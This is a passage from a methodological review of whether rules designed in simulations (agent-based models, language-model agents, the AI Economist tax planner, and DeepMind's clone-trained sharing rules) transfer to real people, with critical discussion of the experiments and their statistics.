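Some agent-based models have forecast outcomes that were not used to set them up, which is harder than fitting past data. In 2023 Poledna and colleagues published a model of the Austrian economy with millions of agents, built from national accounts, business statistics and census data. It was the first agent-based model whose forecasts of such outcomes could compete with those of the statistical and theoretical models that economists normally use. Its agents follow fairly simple rules, and it seems to stand out for how much of it is based on measured data.

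In a 2025 survey of agent-based modelling in economics and finance, Axtell and Farmer credit the method with helping to explain why turbulent trading days cluster, how large trades move prices, and how trouble at one bank spreads to others. These are mostly explanations of known patterns, which other mechanisms might also produce (the question of equifinality), though finance at least has plenty of data for ruling explanations out.

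The Austrian model shows that agent-based models can predict, but by Lucas's argument, this does not show that they can rank policies. The closest parallel to advising an institution would be a model that correctly forecast the effect of a rule change before anyone had tried it. Forecasting growth or explaining market turbulence does not test a model in this way.

### Do language-model agents cure these problems?

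Language models seem to let modellers avoid arbitrary rules, since nobody has to write down how a household decides. But the new agents also worry people who have built older agent-based models. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) discuss these concerns with fellow modellers and suggest productive uses for the new agents.

Larooij and Törnberg have done the most systematic check. They searched the literature in March 2025 and found 35 studies in which language-model agents interact with one another and stand for people. In 15 of these, the only validation was subjective, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Most studies reported a single run. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), made the stronger claim that none had done the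 sensitivity analysis needed to find out which settings mattered. About half did compare their agents with human data or another objective standard, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older models. But the comparison often tested the wrong thing. Several groups who simulated social media checked whether the posts read like real ones, although such simulations are usually meant to show how a change of algorithm affects what people share. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because one person classified all the studies and many were preprints.

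They argue that language models may make the old problems worse. Nobody can trace why a model with billions of parameters chose one action over another, so researchers can no longer analyze the rules as Galan and Izquierdo did. The models' training data also includes the social science literature. If simulated citizens sort themselves into echo chambers, the sorting may result from their interaction, or the model may be reproducing what its training data says about echo chambers. This is a new form of fitting to the past that is harder to detect, because the researcher never chose to use the data.

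Cost also makes the checks harder. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a small simulation, with 100 agents each making 10 choices in each of 100 steps, would cost $5 a run with OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025 and $100 with a stronger one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheaper model or $100,000 with the stronger one. (They give the higher figure as half a million, which seems to be a mistake.) The test that overturned Axelrod's metanorms result involved up to 80 billion decisions on whether to cheat, which would cost about $4 million at the lower price. Even as prices fall, researchers who pay for every decision will still be tempted to stop at 100 generations.

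The more hopeful case comes from Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They rely on three results above all:

- GPT-4 predicted the average effects of treatments in 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with a correlation of 0.91 after adjustment for measurement error.
- A language model that researchers had trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models.
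- Agents built from long interviews with 1,052 Americans predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge five obstacles. Simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some groups, are too agreeable, may reach humanlike answers by unhumanlike means, and may fail in situations unlike those in existing data. In one game they cite, each of two players names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while the median human choice was 17. Anthis and colleagues consider all five obstacles tractable and expect better models to resolve much of the difficulty. In the survey experiments, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5, and 0.91 for GPT-4.

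GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the experimental results, which means they explained about 83% of the variation (the square of 0.91), not the 91% that Anthis and colleagues report. Laypeople who guessed the results reached a correlation of 0.84, so a researcher could have done nearly as well by asking them. Anthis and colleagues note that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

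The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest because they cover different evidence. Larooij and Törnberg left out studies in which agents do not affect one another, and they name the interview-based agents as an example. The headline results in Anthis and colleagues mostly concern people who answer or choose alone. Language models may well predict individual answers accurately while societies built from them remain unreliable. One study in Larooij and Törnberg's review reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike sways later voters, and found it stronger among agents than among people. Such an excess would be a small error in each answer to a survey, but it can grow in a society, where each vote influences the next.

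Better models will probably shrink some of these errors. They will not necessarily help with leaked knowledge, since a stronger model is likely to have memorized more of the literature, and they will not stop researchers from reporting only one run. Research practice also still fell short in the summer of 2026. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulations and found that fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that did check found less variation. Wu and colleagues point out that groups of near-identical agents often settle into outcomes that could be worked out mathematically without a simulation. They recommend limiting claims from such groups to qualitative, group-level patterns. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* lists the wording of a prompt and the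 point at which an agent's memory is cut off among the details that can dominate an outcome without being noticed, much as Axelrod's tie rule could.

Optimists and sceptics hold similar views on using simulations for institutional advice. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations now for pilot studies and exploration, and rank tests of large government policies among the most difficult uses. Larooij and Törnberg also see the best prospects in early theorising. Anthis and colleagues suggest that researchers could partly validate a simulated policy by testing its components on people. Such tests would catch agents that respond wrongly to a single decision, but they would miss failures like that of Axelrod's norm, which came about through thousands of generations of interaction.

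## Did a tax schedule designed on reinforcement-learning agents work on people?

Few researchers who simulate economies have tested on people the rules that their agents helped to design. In taxation, the main exception is *The AI Economist*, first released in 2020 by a team from the software company Salesforce and Harvard University. Zheng and colleagues picked one of the schedules that their tax planner had learned and paid Americans to play a simplified version of the simulated workers' game under it. The schedule did about as well as the best conventional one and better than no tax at all. But the 16% improvement in their simulation came from a planner that adjusted its rates as the simulation ran, and the experiment with people did not include that planner.

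### A world of wood, stone and houses

The simulated economy is a 25-by-25 grid that water mostly divides into four quadrants. One quadrant holds wood, one stone, one both and one neither. Four agents walk around, collect materials and build houses. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Agents can also buy and sell materials on an open market. Everything they do takes labour, and each agent's reward is a utility that rises with its coins, by a little less for each extra coin, and falls with its labour.

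A game lasts 1,000 steps and contains ten tax periods. At the end of each period, the four agents pay tax on what they earned in it, and the revenue goes back to them in equal shares. The seven tax brackets follow those of the US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000.

Without a tax, the two least skilled agents learned to stop building and live off selling wood and stone, while the most skilled one mostly built. Zheng and colleagues had not programmed these roles, and they take them as a sign that the simulation works like an economy. But as with the self-interested agents in the public goods game, this is weak evidence about people, because economic theory predicts specialisation for any agents that maximise their own utility.

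### Two levels of learning

The workers learn by trial and error which actions raise their utility under the current tax rates. The planner, a separate neural network, picks a rate for every bracket at the start of each tax period, in steps of 5 percentage points. It earns a reward when social welfare rises. It has data on the workers' positions, possessions and incomes, but not on their skill or labour.

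A new tax changes which work pays, and when the workers change what they do, the tax has different effects. This can easily make training collapse, because a worker that meets a 90% tax before it has learned to earn anything may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced taxes gradually. The workers trained for 50 million steps without any, and the highest rate the planner could set then rose from 10% to 100%. The researchers also rewarded the planner for keeping some randomness in its choices, so that it would continue exploring.

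### The planner's goal and the benchmark

The planner's main goal was equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins that the agents own. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same:

$$\text{score} = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right) \times \text{total coins}$$

This looks like an even compromise between the two aims, but it leans strongly towards the poor. For four agents with $x_1$ coins for the poorest up to $x_4$ for the richest, the formula simplifies to

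$$\text{score} = 2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 0 \cdot x_4$$

An extra coin for the richest agent therefore adds nothing to the score, unless taxes or trade pass some of it on. If the four agents own 50, 100, 150 and 300 coins, the score is 333, and it stays the same if the richest owns 3,000. A government with a different view of fairness would want a different planner, which the method allows because the designer can choose any goal.

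The strongest benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra coin of income at each income level $z$:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e}$$

Raising the rate at income $z$ collects money from everyone who earns more than $z$. $G(z)$ is the value that the planner places on a coin in those people's hands, compared with a coin in the average person's. The higher rate also discourages people who earn about $z$ from earning more. This loss depends on the elasticity $e$ and on $\alpha(z)$, which measures how many of these people there are relative to the people above them. With $G = 0.4$, $\alpha = 2$ and $e = 0.5$, the best rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. With an elasticity of 1, it drops to 23%. If $G = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the formula becomes the flat tax's $1/(1+e)$.

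Zheng and colleagues estimated the formula's elasticity from the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates of the simulated workers. They also compared the planner with the 2018 US federal rates and with no tax.

### What happened in the simulation

The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, which came second. Compared with no tax, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%, so its score was roughly 31% higher. The Saez formula scored about 13% higher than no tax. The Saez rates mostly fell as income rose, whereas the planner set a high rate at the very top, a lower one on incomes between 160 and 510 coins, and a mixture of rates below that.

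Trade contributed to the planner's advantage. Under the planner's rates, the most skilled agent gathered less wood and stone itself and bought more from the others than it did under the Saez rates, so a larger part of its earnings reached the poorer agents before anyone paid tax.

The workers shifted income between tax periods by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose a schedule takes 40% of the first 100 coins in a period and 10% of anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, but one that earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other pays only 50. Alternating saves tax only where rates fall as income rises. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 20 and the alternating one 50. In a later version of the work, Zheng and colleagues found no such gaming under the US rates, which rise with income.

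This may be the finding that carries over to people most directly, because the saving follows from the arithmetic of the schedule. It is available to anyone who can choose when to be paid, even if they are otherwise nothing like the agents. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* suggests using agents to look for loopholes in proposed taxes. Finding a loophole does not show how many people would use it, and Zheng and colleagues do not report whether their human players used this one.

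### The experiment with people

The participants were US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They played in groups of four and were not allowed to communicate. Each group was to play four games in random order, one each under no tax, the US rates, the Saez rates and the planner's schedule. Everyone had first passed a practice round of the same game with no information about taxes. Players received $5 plus a bonus that grew with their utility, which came to $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

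The game they played differed from the agents' game in several ways.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Open market for wood and stone | None |
| Cost of labour | Every action costs something | Only building does, at 50% more per house |
| Length | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps in five minutes |
| Income brackets | US brackets, one coin per $1,000 | The same brackets divided by three |
| Planner's taxes | Rates that can change every period | One fixed schedule, "Camelback" |
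| Saez taxes | Recalculated every period | Average rates from the simulation, fixed |
| Help with decisions | None | A count of the houses still worth building |

Zheng and colleagues removed trade because none of the trading screens they tried was usable enough. All four players then had to gather and build for themselves, so the planner's taxes could not help poorer players sell more, as they had helped poorer agents. The researchers also divided the bracket thresholds by three, because people produced much less than agents did and hardly anyone would otherwise have reached the higher brackets. The Camelback schedule, named for its shape, taxes incomes between 39 and 160 coins more heavily than the other schedules do. After the division, that range was roughly 13 to 54 coins.

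The game showed players how many more houses they could build in the current tax period before the tax made building unprofitable. Zheng and colleagues added this count because it helped participants understand the game and made the results less noisy. But a test of transfer has to find out how people respond to a tax, and the count gave them the rational response. Real taxpayers who overlook or misread a tax have no such help. The count probably made people behave more like the agents than they would have without it.

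Zheng and colleagues ran two batches of games. In the first, they formed each new group from whoever was available, and 58 participants played 57 games. In the second, each group of four stayed together for the whole sequence, and 57 participants played 68 games. Some players lost their connection or did not move, so the researchers dropped every game in which the four players together earned less than 1,000 coins. This left 51 games in the first batch and 60 games, with 51 participants, in the second.

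In the first batch, Camelback was comparable to the Saez schedule on equality times productivity. They describe it as better than both the US rates and no tax, but only the advantage over no tax was statistically significant. For the second batch they report a different measure, an average of the players' utilities weighted by the inverse of their final coins, so a player who ends with 50 coins counts four times as much as one who ends with 200. Camelback beat all three alternatives on this measure, each by a statistically significant margin.

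### How much weight the results can carry

The result on weighted welfare is the stronger of the two. In the second batch, Zheng and colleagues treated each group as one data point, which is right because the four players in a game produce a single score between them. In the first batch they counted each participant separately, which overstates the amount of evidence. The first batch had only about 13 games per tax system, and the second about 15.

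Camelback's clear win on weighted welfare among people is good news for the schedule, but the simulation had not predicted it. In the simulation, Camelback had only been competitive with the Saez schedule on this measure, and its planner had been trained to maximize equality times productivity. The researchers show each measure for only one batch, so readers cannot check whether Camelback would also have won in the first batch.

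Dropping games with low total earnings could also bias the comparison, because total earnings are half of the score. If a tax discouraged people from working, some of its worst games might have fallen below 1,000 coins and been left out of its average. The researchers dropped 14 of 125 games and do not report how many came from each tax system. Bad connections probably explain most of the dropped games, but a rule based on connection records or movement would have avoided this risk.

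Unlike the agents, people also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and some found ways to trap others in corners. This made productivity vary a lot from game to game. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trade was partly responsible, since an agent that can profit from selling to a neighbour has little reason to wall it off. They also think that people commonly expect blocking to be a good strategy. Training agents in the version without trade would show whether they start blocking too, but the researchers report no such run, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the players and how much from the game.

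The researchers chose Camelback from a set of planners that had matched or beaten the benchmarks in simulation. They found that planners trained to keep a lot of randomness in their choices transferred less well, so simulated scores alone were not enough to choose a planner for people. They give no figures for this comparison. If they discovered the difference by testing several planners on people, then human data helped select Camelback, and its results probably make it look a little better than it is.

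Brookings focuses on the agents' skill, calling them "preternaturally rational". Even with the extra guidance on the screen, people often scored lower utility than the agents. Brookings adds that the economy of wood and stone is too simple to produce realistic behaviour, and that even a very accurate virtual economy would not guarantee realistic agents. In the 2022 version of their work, Zheng and colleagues defend rational agents on the ground that people are most likely to behave rationally when stakes are high and decisions are repeated, as they are in taxation. Their own experiment is a poor test of that defence, because the average bonus was about $1.57 a game and a tax "year" lasted 30 seconds. People who earn a salary under the same tax law for decades may behave more like the agents than the participants did, but they may also behave less like them, because they can respond in ways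 that the game leaves out.

### Why the 16% neither transferred nor shrank

The 16% gain in simulation and the tie among people came from different taxes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain that faded. The planner that beat the Saez formula by 16% could reset its rates in each of the ten periods in response to earlier events. Camelback is a single set of rates that was only competitive with Saez in simulation, and it tied with Saez among people on the same measure. The ranking therefore held, but a tie is easy to reproduce when games vary as much as these did.

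Testing whether the 16% gain transfers would require people to play under the adaptive planner, which Zheng and colleagues suggest for future research. It would also require more games. Suppose, for illustration, that scores typically vary by 30% around their average. With 13 games per tax system, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 12%, so a true gain of 16% would usually fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers reduced this error by comparing the same players under both taxes, but their first batch could still easily have missed a gain of that size.

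Another reason not to treat 16% as a fixed result for people to reproduce is that the gain depends on how well the researchers tuned the benchmark. In their 2022 *Science Advances* paper, Zheng and colleagues replaced the estimated elasticity in the Saez formula with the value that worked best. The planner's lead was then 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. Other parts of the simulation had also changed, so the better benchmark may not explain the whole drop. In one of the ten-agent worlds, the planner's lead over the ordinary US rates was not statistically significant.

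The 2022 version reports no experiment with people, but one of its findings bears on the earlier experiment. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training in the same world, the planner arrived at similar schedules, with a median distance of 0.15 between them, compared with 0.57 between schedules from different worlds. The game that people played, with no trade and free movement, was in effect a different world, so its best schedule was probably not Camelback. Camelback still performed decently there, which suggests some robustness, but a planner trained on the simplified game might have done better.

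### Tax planners built on language models

Later tax simulators have mostly replaced the trained workers with language models. The LLM Economist, which Karten and colleagues built in 2025, has 100 workers, all running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The researchers drew the workers' skills from a curve fitted to 2023 US census survey data, so the spread of incomes at 40 hours a week resembles the real one. The planner, also a language model, reads a summary of incomes, utilities and its best schedules so far, then shifts each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points. Each tax year lasts 128 steps because the workers needed about 120 to finish adjusting to new rates.

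The planner's schedule raised simulated welfare by 93% over the US rates, but a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues found the second schedule by trying many small changes to the planner's own and keeping the best one, so a simple search near the planner's answer could improve on it by about 10%. The planner had beaten a Saez schedule in 2020, but that schedule came from a formula with an estimated elasticity, while the 2025 one came from a search by trial.

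A 93% gain would be astonishing for a real tax reform, but this one comes from the version with the dissatisfaction penalty, which can halve a worker's utility. In that version, the language model judges whether each worker is satisfied, based on the worker's character. One entrepreneur, for example, is satisfied because it keeps 68% of its next dollar and wanted at least 65%. If every worker were dissatisfied under the US rates and satisfied under the new ones, total welfare would double even if nobody changed their hours. In one example from Karten and colleagues, the penalty lowered a worker's utility by about 30,000 units at the start and by almost nothing at the end. A large part of the 93% may therefore reflect the size of a penalty that depends on the model's own judgments.

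*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months. Each household is a language model given a name, age, city and job, such as a 58-year-old in San Antonio who delivers newspapers. Every month it sets its willingness to work and the share of its money to spend, and every quarter it reviews its past decisions. The planner, also a language model, receives everyone's income and wealth and is told to set the tax rates it considers best for society. Its rates scored about the same as Saez and US rates on equality times productivity for the first 40 months, and higher after that.

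Wang and colleagues call the planner robust because it still did well on two other language models, apart from a slight drop late in the simulation with one of them. But they changed only the model behind the planner. They should also have changed the model behind the households, because whether a tax would work on people depends much more on the households.

TaxAgent and the AI Economist also reach opposite results about taxes and productivity. In the AI Economist, the economy without taxes is always the most productive, because taxes discourage work. In TaxAgent it is the least productive, with unemployment above 10%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two economies are designed. In the AI Economist, a house earns its builder the same number of coins however many houses there are, so demand never runs short. In TaxAgent, prices and wages fall when households buy less than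 the economy produces, and giving tax revenue to households that spend it can keep wages up. The two papers also measure productivity differently, as Wang and colleagues use average wealth. Each mechanism may matter in a real economy, and running either simulation for longer would not show which matters more.

Work from 2026 still measures success inside the simulation. In *Economic World Model* (2026), language-model agents test candidate tax policies in a simulated economy before choosing one. Their choices raised simulated GDP by 8.89% compared with agents that decided directly, and by 10.29% when the economy suffered a shock. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, describes the LLM Economist as a promising way to study conditions nobody has yet observed, but cautions that the simulated behaviour may reflect the language model's biases rather than the population's.

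Neither Karten and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a test on people, and nobody else seems to have run one with a later tax simulator, though a small trial would be easy to miss. The Camelback experiment, which produced 111 usable five-minute games, may still be the only one in which people played under a tax schedule designed on learning agents. The most similar work is *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), which used imitations of human players to optimise a rule for sharing out money in a group game.

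## Does training the simulated players on human data make rules transfer better?

Zheng and colleagues trained their simulated workers without any data on how people behave. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead recorded thousands of people playing a game, trained behavioural clones on the recordings, and searched for a rule that worked well on the clones. They then tested the rule on new people, and in one experiment compared it with a rule designed on simulated players whose only goal was coins.

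### The loop

The method has five steps:

1. Groups of people play a game online for real money, under several different rules.
2. The researchers train behavioural clones on the recordings.
3. Another neural network, the planner, sets the rule in simulated games among the clones. Reinforcement learning adjusts the planner towards a goal, such as winning the clones' votes.
4. New people play under the planner's rule and under rival rules.
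5. The researchers add the new games to the recordings, train better clones, and use them to train a better planner.

The planner needs clones because it takes many games to learn. In the best-known study, it practised on about 10 million simulated games, while the recordings contained 4,809 real ones.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by people who did much of this research, describes a paradox at the centre of the method. A planner needs good clones to find a good rule, but good clones need recordings of people playing under that rule before anyone has found it. This is the Lucas critique again. The researchers address it by repeating the loop, so that each new set of recordings shows how people respond to rules closer to the one the planner will finally choose.

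### Voting on how to share a pot

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, applied the loop to the four-player public goods game, with ten rounds and the same multiplier of 1.6. In every round, one rich player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal amount of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group.

The researchers wrote three rival rules by hand. Two of them, equal shares and pay by contribution, are the equal and proportional sharing from the opening example. The third pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they gave, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. The table shows what players hold after one round if the rich player starts with 10 coins and the others with 2 each.

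| Sharing rule | Everyone gives everything | Only the rich player gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Rich 6.4, others 6.4 | Rich 12.4, others 2.4 |
| Pay by contribution | Rich 16, others 3.2 | Rich 10, others 3.2 |
| Pay by share of endowment | Rich 6.4, others 6.4 | Rich 10, others 3.2 |

Paying players by the share of their endowment they contribute favors the poorer players, but it gives a selfish rich player a reason to keep everything. The others then end the round with half as much. Koster and colleagues saw signs of this in people. Under this rule the poorer players gave more as the rounds went on, but the rich player did not, and rich players gave less when the others in their group were poorer. To be popular, a rule has to pay the poorer majority well while keeping the rich player, who funds most of the pot, willing to contribute.

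The clones received the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players and returned a probability for each number of coins from 0 to 10. They also needed a way to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout they had received relative to their endowment, so the researchers gave the clones this formula:

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ is the sum of a player's payouts under rule A, each divided by the player's endowment. A clone votes for A with 80% probability if its payouts add up to one endowment more under A than under B. The researchers trained the planner to win votes against the rule of paying by share of endowment, which had won a tournament among the clones. The planner has no memory, so it divides each round's pot using only that round's endowments and contributions.

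The resulting rule also pays largely by share of endowment, but it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their coins. To test it, the researchers had new groups play ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order. Each player then voted on which rule to play under again for money. The clone-trained rule won 513 of 776 votes (66.2%) against equal shares, 450 of 740 (60.8%) against paying by contribution, and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against paying by share of endowment.

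*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the study's preprint, breaks down the votes by endowment and gives the clones' forecasts, shown in brackets below.

| Coins of the three other players | Votes against equal shares | Votes against pay by contribution | Votes against pay by share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% (60.5%) | 62.2% (60.6%) | 43.5% (51.3%) |
| 4 | 70.3% (61.7%) | 66.7% (54.6%) | 51.8% (51.0%) |
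| 6 | 62.8% (64.4%) | 58.3% (53.0%) | 58.2% (51.6%) |
| 8 | 68.8% (64.2%) | 57.5% (52.3%) | 51.1% (51.5%) |
| 10 | 70.7% (67.5%) | 59.9% (52.1%) | 64.5% (51.9%) |

The clones forecast a majority for the new rule in all 15 comparisons, and it won a majority of human votes in 14 of them. The exception was the most unequal group, where it lost to paying by share of endowment, 162 votes to 210. Koster and colleagues pool the two most unequal groups, where the new rule took 47.4% of the votes, and conclude that there was no reliable difference. Their published test checks only whether the new rule was ahead, so it cannot show whether it was behind. But the vote count overstates the evidence for a real loss, because four people who have just played together do not vote independently.

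The clones were much worse at forecasting margins. Against the toughest rival they forecast 51% to 52% in every group, while the human vote ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. When all four players have 10 coins, paying by contribution and paying by share of endowment are the same rule, so the last row contains two tests of one comparison. The new rule got about 60% of the human vote in one and 65% in the other, and the clones forecast 52% both times. The voting formula may explain part of the gap. Koster and colleagues found that human votes in the contests with these two rivals leaned towards the new rule even after they accounted for payouts and contributions, so something missing from the clones also influenced how people voted.

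The researchers also trained 61 former players for up to an hour to act as referees who divided the pot, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the clone-trained rule to these referees by 62.4% to 37.6%. The referees' payouts depended less on what players had given, and they rewarded poorer players too little for giving most of what they had. The referees had practised on only a few games, so this comparison shows that the clone-trained rule is better than what a briefly trained person would do, but not how it compares with a rule refined by experts.

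### Clones against reward-maximisers

None of these votes shows that the human recordings mattered. For that, Koster and colleagues replaced the clones with "rational players", which learn to earn more coins and have never seen human play. Each has a number $g_i$, called generosity, which sets its contribution $c_i$ out of its endowment $e_i$. After every round it adjusts its generosity:

$$c_i = \frac{e_i}{1+e^{-g_i}}, \qquad g_i \leftarrow g_i + \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_i}\left[\,y_i + e_i - c_i\,\right]$$

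The bracket is what the player holds at the end of the round, where $y_i$ is its payout, and $\alpha_i$ is how fast it learns. The player works out whether giving slightly more would have earned it more coins in that round if everyone else's giving had stayed the same, and adjusts its generosity in that direction. For example, its generosity rises if each coin it gives brings back 1.6 coins and falls if each brings back 0.4.

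The researchers trained another planner on these players and kept everything else the same. They then had 736 new people play under both planners' rules, and 421 of them (57.2%) voted for the rule trained on clones.

The rule trained on rational players paid most of the pot to the three poorer players when endowments were unequal. Since they cast three of the four votes, this could win elections as long as the rich player kept giving, but rich human players soon stopped. In the most unequal groups the rich player holds 10 of the 16 coins, so a full pot shrinks from 25.6 coins to 9.6 when that player gives nothing. Groups earned less in total than under the clone-trained rule, and the poorer players were worse off too.

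With equal endowments, the two rules behaved almost identically and the vote was 71 to 77. Koster and colleagues take this to mean that rational players may be a good model of people when the starting conditions are fair. The human data probably added little there because a rule that pays givers well appeals to both selfish and fair-minded players. Human data should matter more when a rule has to trade off one group's interests against another's, as it does in taxation and most other real institutions.

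However, the advantage of human data was moderate and uneven. The clone-trained rule won about 66% of the votes in groups where the other players had 6 or 8 coins, but only 53% where they had 2 or 4. The comparison also tests only the value of imitating how people contribute, not the value of knowing how they vote, because both planners used the voting formula that came from human data. In addition, the rational players considered only the round they had just played. Selfish players who planned ahead might have led to a better rule.

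Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, provide evidence that human data are not always necessary. They trained a planner on simulated players that learn in a similar way, using no human recordings. Each time the players had spent ten rounds adapting to a fixed sharing rule, the planner changed the rule to raise the total payoff over all ten rounds, so it learned to take the players' learning into account. They then tested the rule on 236 groups of people, with endowments in the proportions 10, 5, 4 and 3. The groups earned more under this rule than under equal shares, random shares or either proportional rule.

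This is a weaker test than the vote. When people dropped out, a program that gave random amounts replaced them. The researchers excluded the program's choices, 39% of all responses, from their analysis, but the people who stayed had still been playing with it. The researchers graph the human results but report no statistical test.

If the result is right, the planners' different goals may explain why it seems to conflict with the vote. The Good Shepherd planner maximised total payoff, and making giving profitable is enough to achieve that with most players. The other planner had to win votes, which depend on how a rule divides the money as well as on the total. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared clones and reward-maximisers under both goals.

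### A pool that can run dry

In the public goods game, players get new coins every round whatever happened before, but overusing a fishery or a forest leaves less for later. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, therefore built a game around a common pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner offers units from the pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can never exceed 200. The players can sustain the pool if they return on average 1/1.4 of what they get, or about 71%.

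A screenshot in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) shows a round in which four players receive 50 units each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8, so the pool shrinks by more than two thirds in a single round. Equal offers would then give each player 14.7 units, including the two who returned nothing. Offers in proportion to the last return would give 19.6 and 39.2 units to the two who returned something and nothing to the others, who would be shut out for the rest of the game because they would have no units to return.

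The researchers trained clones on 537 games, most of them played under blends of these two rules, and trained a planner to maximise what the clones kept over 40 rounds. They then tested 160 groups of four people, 40 under the planner and 40 under each of three hand-written rules: equal, proportional, and half of each. The planner's groups kept about 150% more than the groups under the proportional rule, the best of the three. They also split what they kept more equally, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with almost 0.4. No group under the proportional rule still had all four players active in the last round.

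The planner made its offers more equal when the pool was full and favoured reliable players when it was low. When players returned too little, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer, which gave them a chance to rejoin.

Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula. With $R$ units in the pool, and $c_i$ as the amount that player $i$ returned in the last round, the offer is

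$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The weight $w$ on equal offers is about 0.32 when the pool holds 190 units, 0.10 at 180, and practically zero at 100. A player who returned nothing in the last round is therefore offered about 15 units when the pool holds 190 and none when it holds 100. The researchers chose the exponent 22 by trying many values on the clones.

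The clones were not trained on any games people had played under this formula, and they predicted that it would do about as well as the planner. In the experiment with people, both beat the proportional rule, neither earned significantly more than the other, and the formula produced the most equal outcomes. This was a successful held-out intervention, which is better evidence than any match between the clones and the games they were trained on. It is also better evidence than the tax experiment provided, because the clones made a prediction that the experiment could have contradicted.

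Koster and colleagues go too far in concluding that their model of human play could in theory evaluate any new mechanism. The clones were trained on recordings of people playing under equal offers, proportional offers and many blends of the two. The formula is also a blend, new only in that the proportions depend on the size of the pool. To evaluate a rule that let players fine each other or vote somebody out, the clones would have to predict behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

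The researchers then retrained the clones on 990 games, including some played under the planner and the formula, and used the clones to train a new planner. With 80 groups under each rule, the new planner earned people more than the formula did, though the difference was only just significant, and the formula again gave more equal outcomes. But in a questionnaire, players rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. The instructions may explain part of this preference. Players under the formula read how it would treat them when the pool was full and when it was low, while players under the planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each person also rated only the rule they had played under, so nobody chose between the two. The ratings still matter for institutions, because people have to accept a rule as well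 as earn money under it, and the planner's goal did not include acceptance.

A last experiment partly tested whether the effect survives experience. The same groups played three games in a row, and each game could end after any round from the 25th onwards. The new planner beat the proportional rule in all three games, even though the researchers had told the proportional groups that keeping 29% of each offer would sustain the pool. The planner's lead grew, because its groups earned more from game to game while the others earned less. This is encouraging, but the three games took less than an hour, and a fishing quota has to work for decades. Simulations with the clones suggest that the first planner could sustain a pool for 271 rounds on average, compared with 105 under the proportional rule, but no group of people has played for that long.

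A planner can also change who interacts with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee and colleagues trained a planner in simulation to recommend which links to make or break in a network of 16 players, who could pay to benefit their neighbours. When people played the game for money, about 78% of their choices were cooperative by the end with the planner, compared with about 43% in fixed networks. The planner moved uncooperative players into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods instead of isolating them, and many of them began to cooperate.

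### How quickly the clones go out of date

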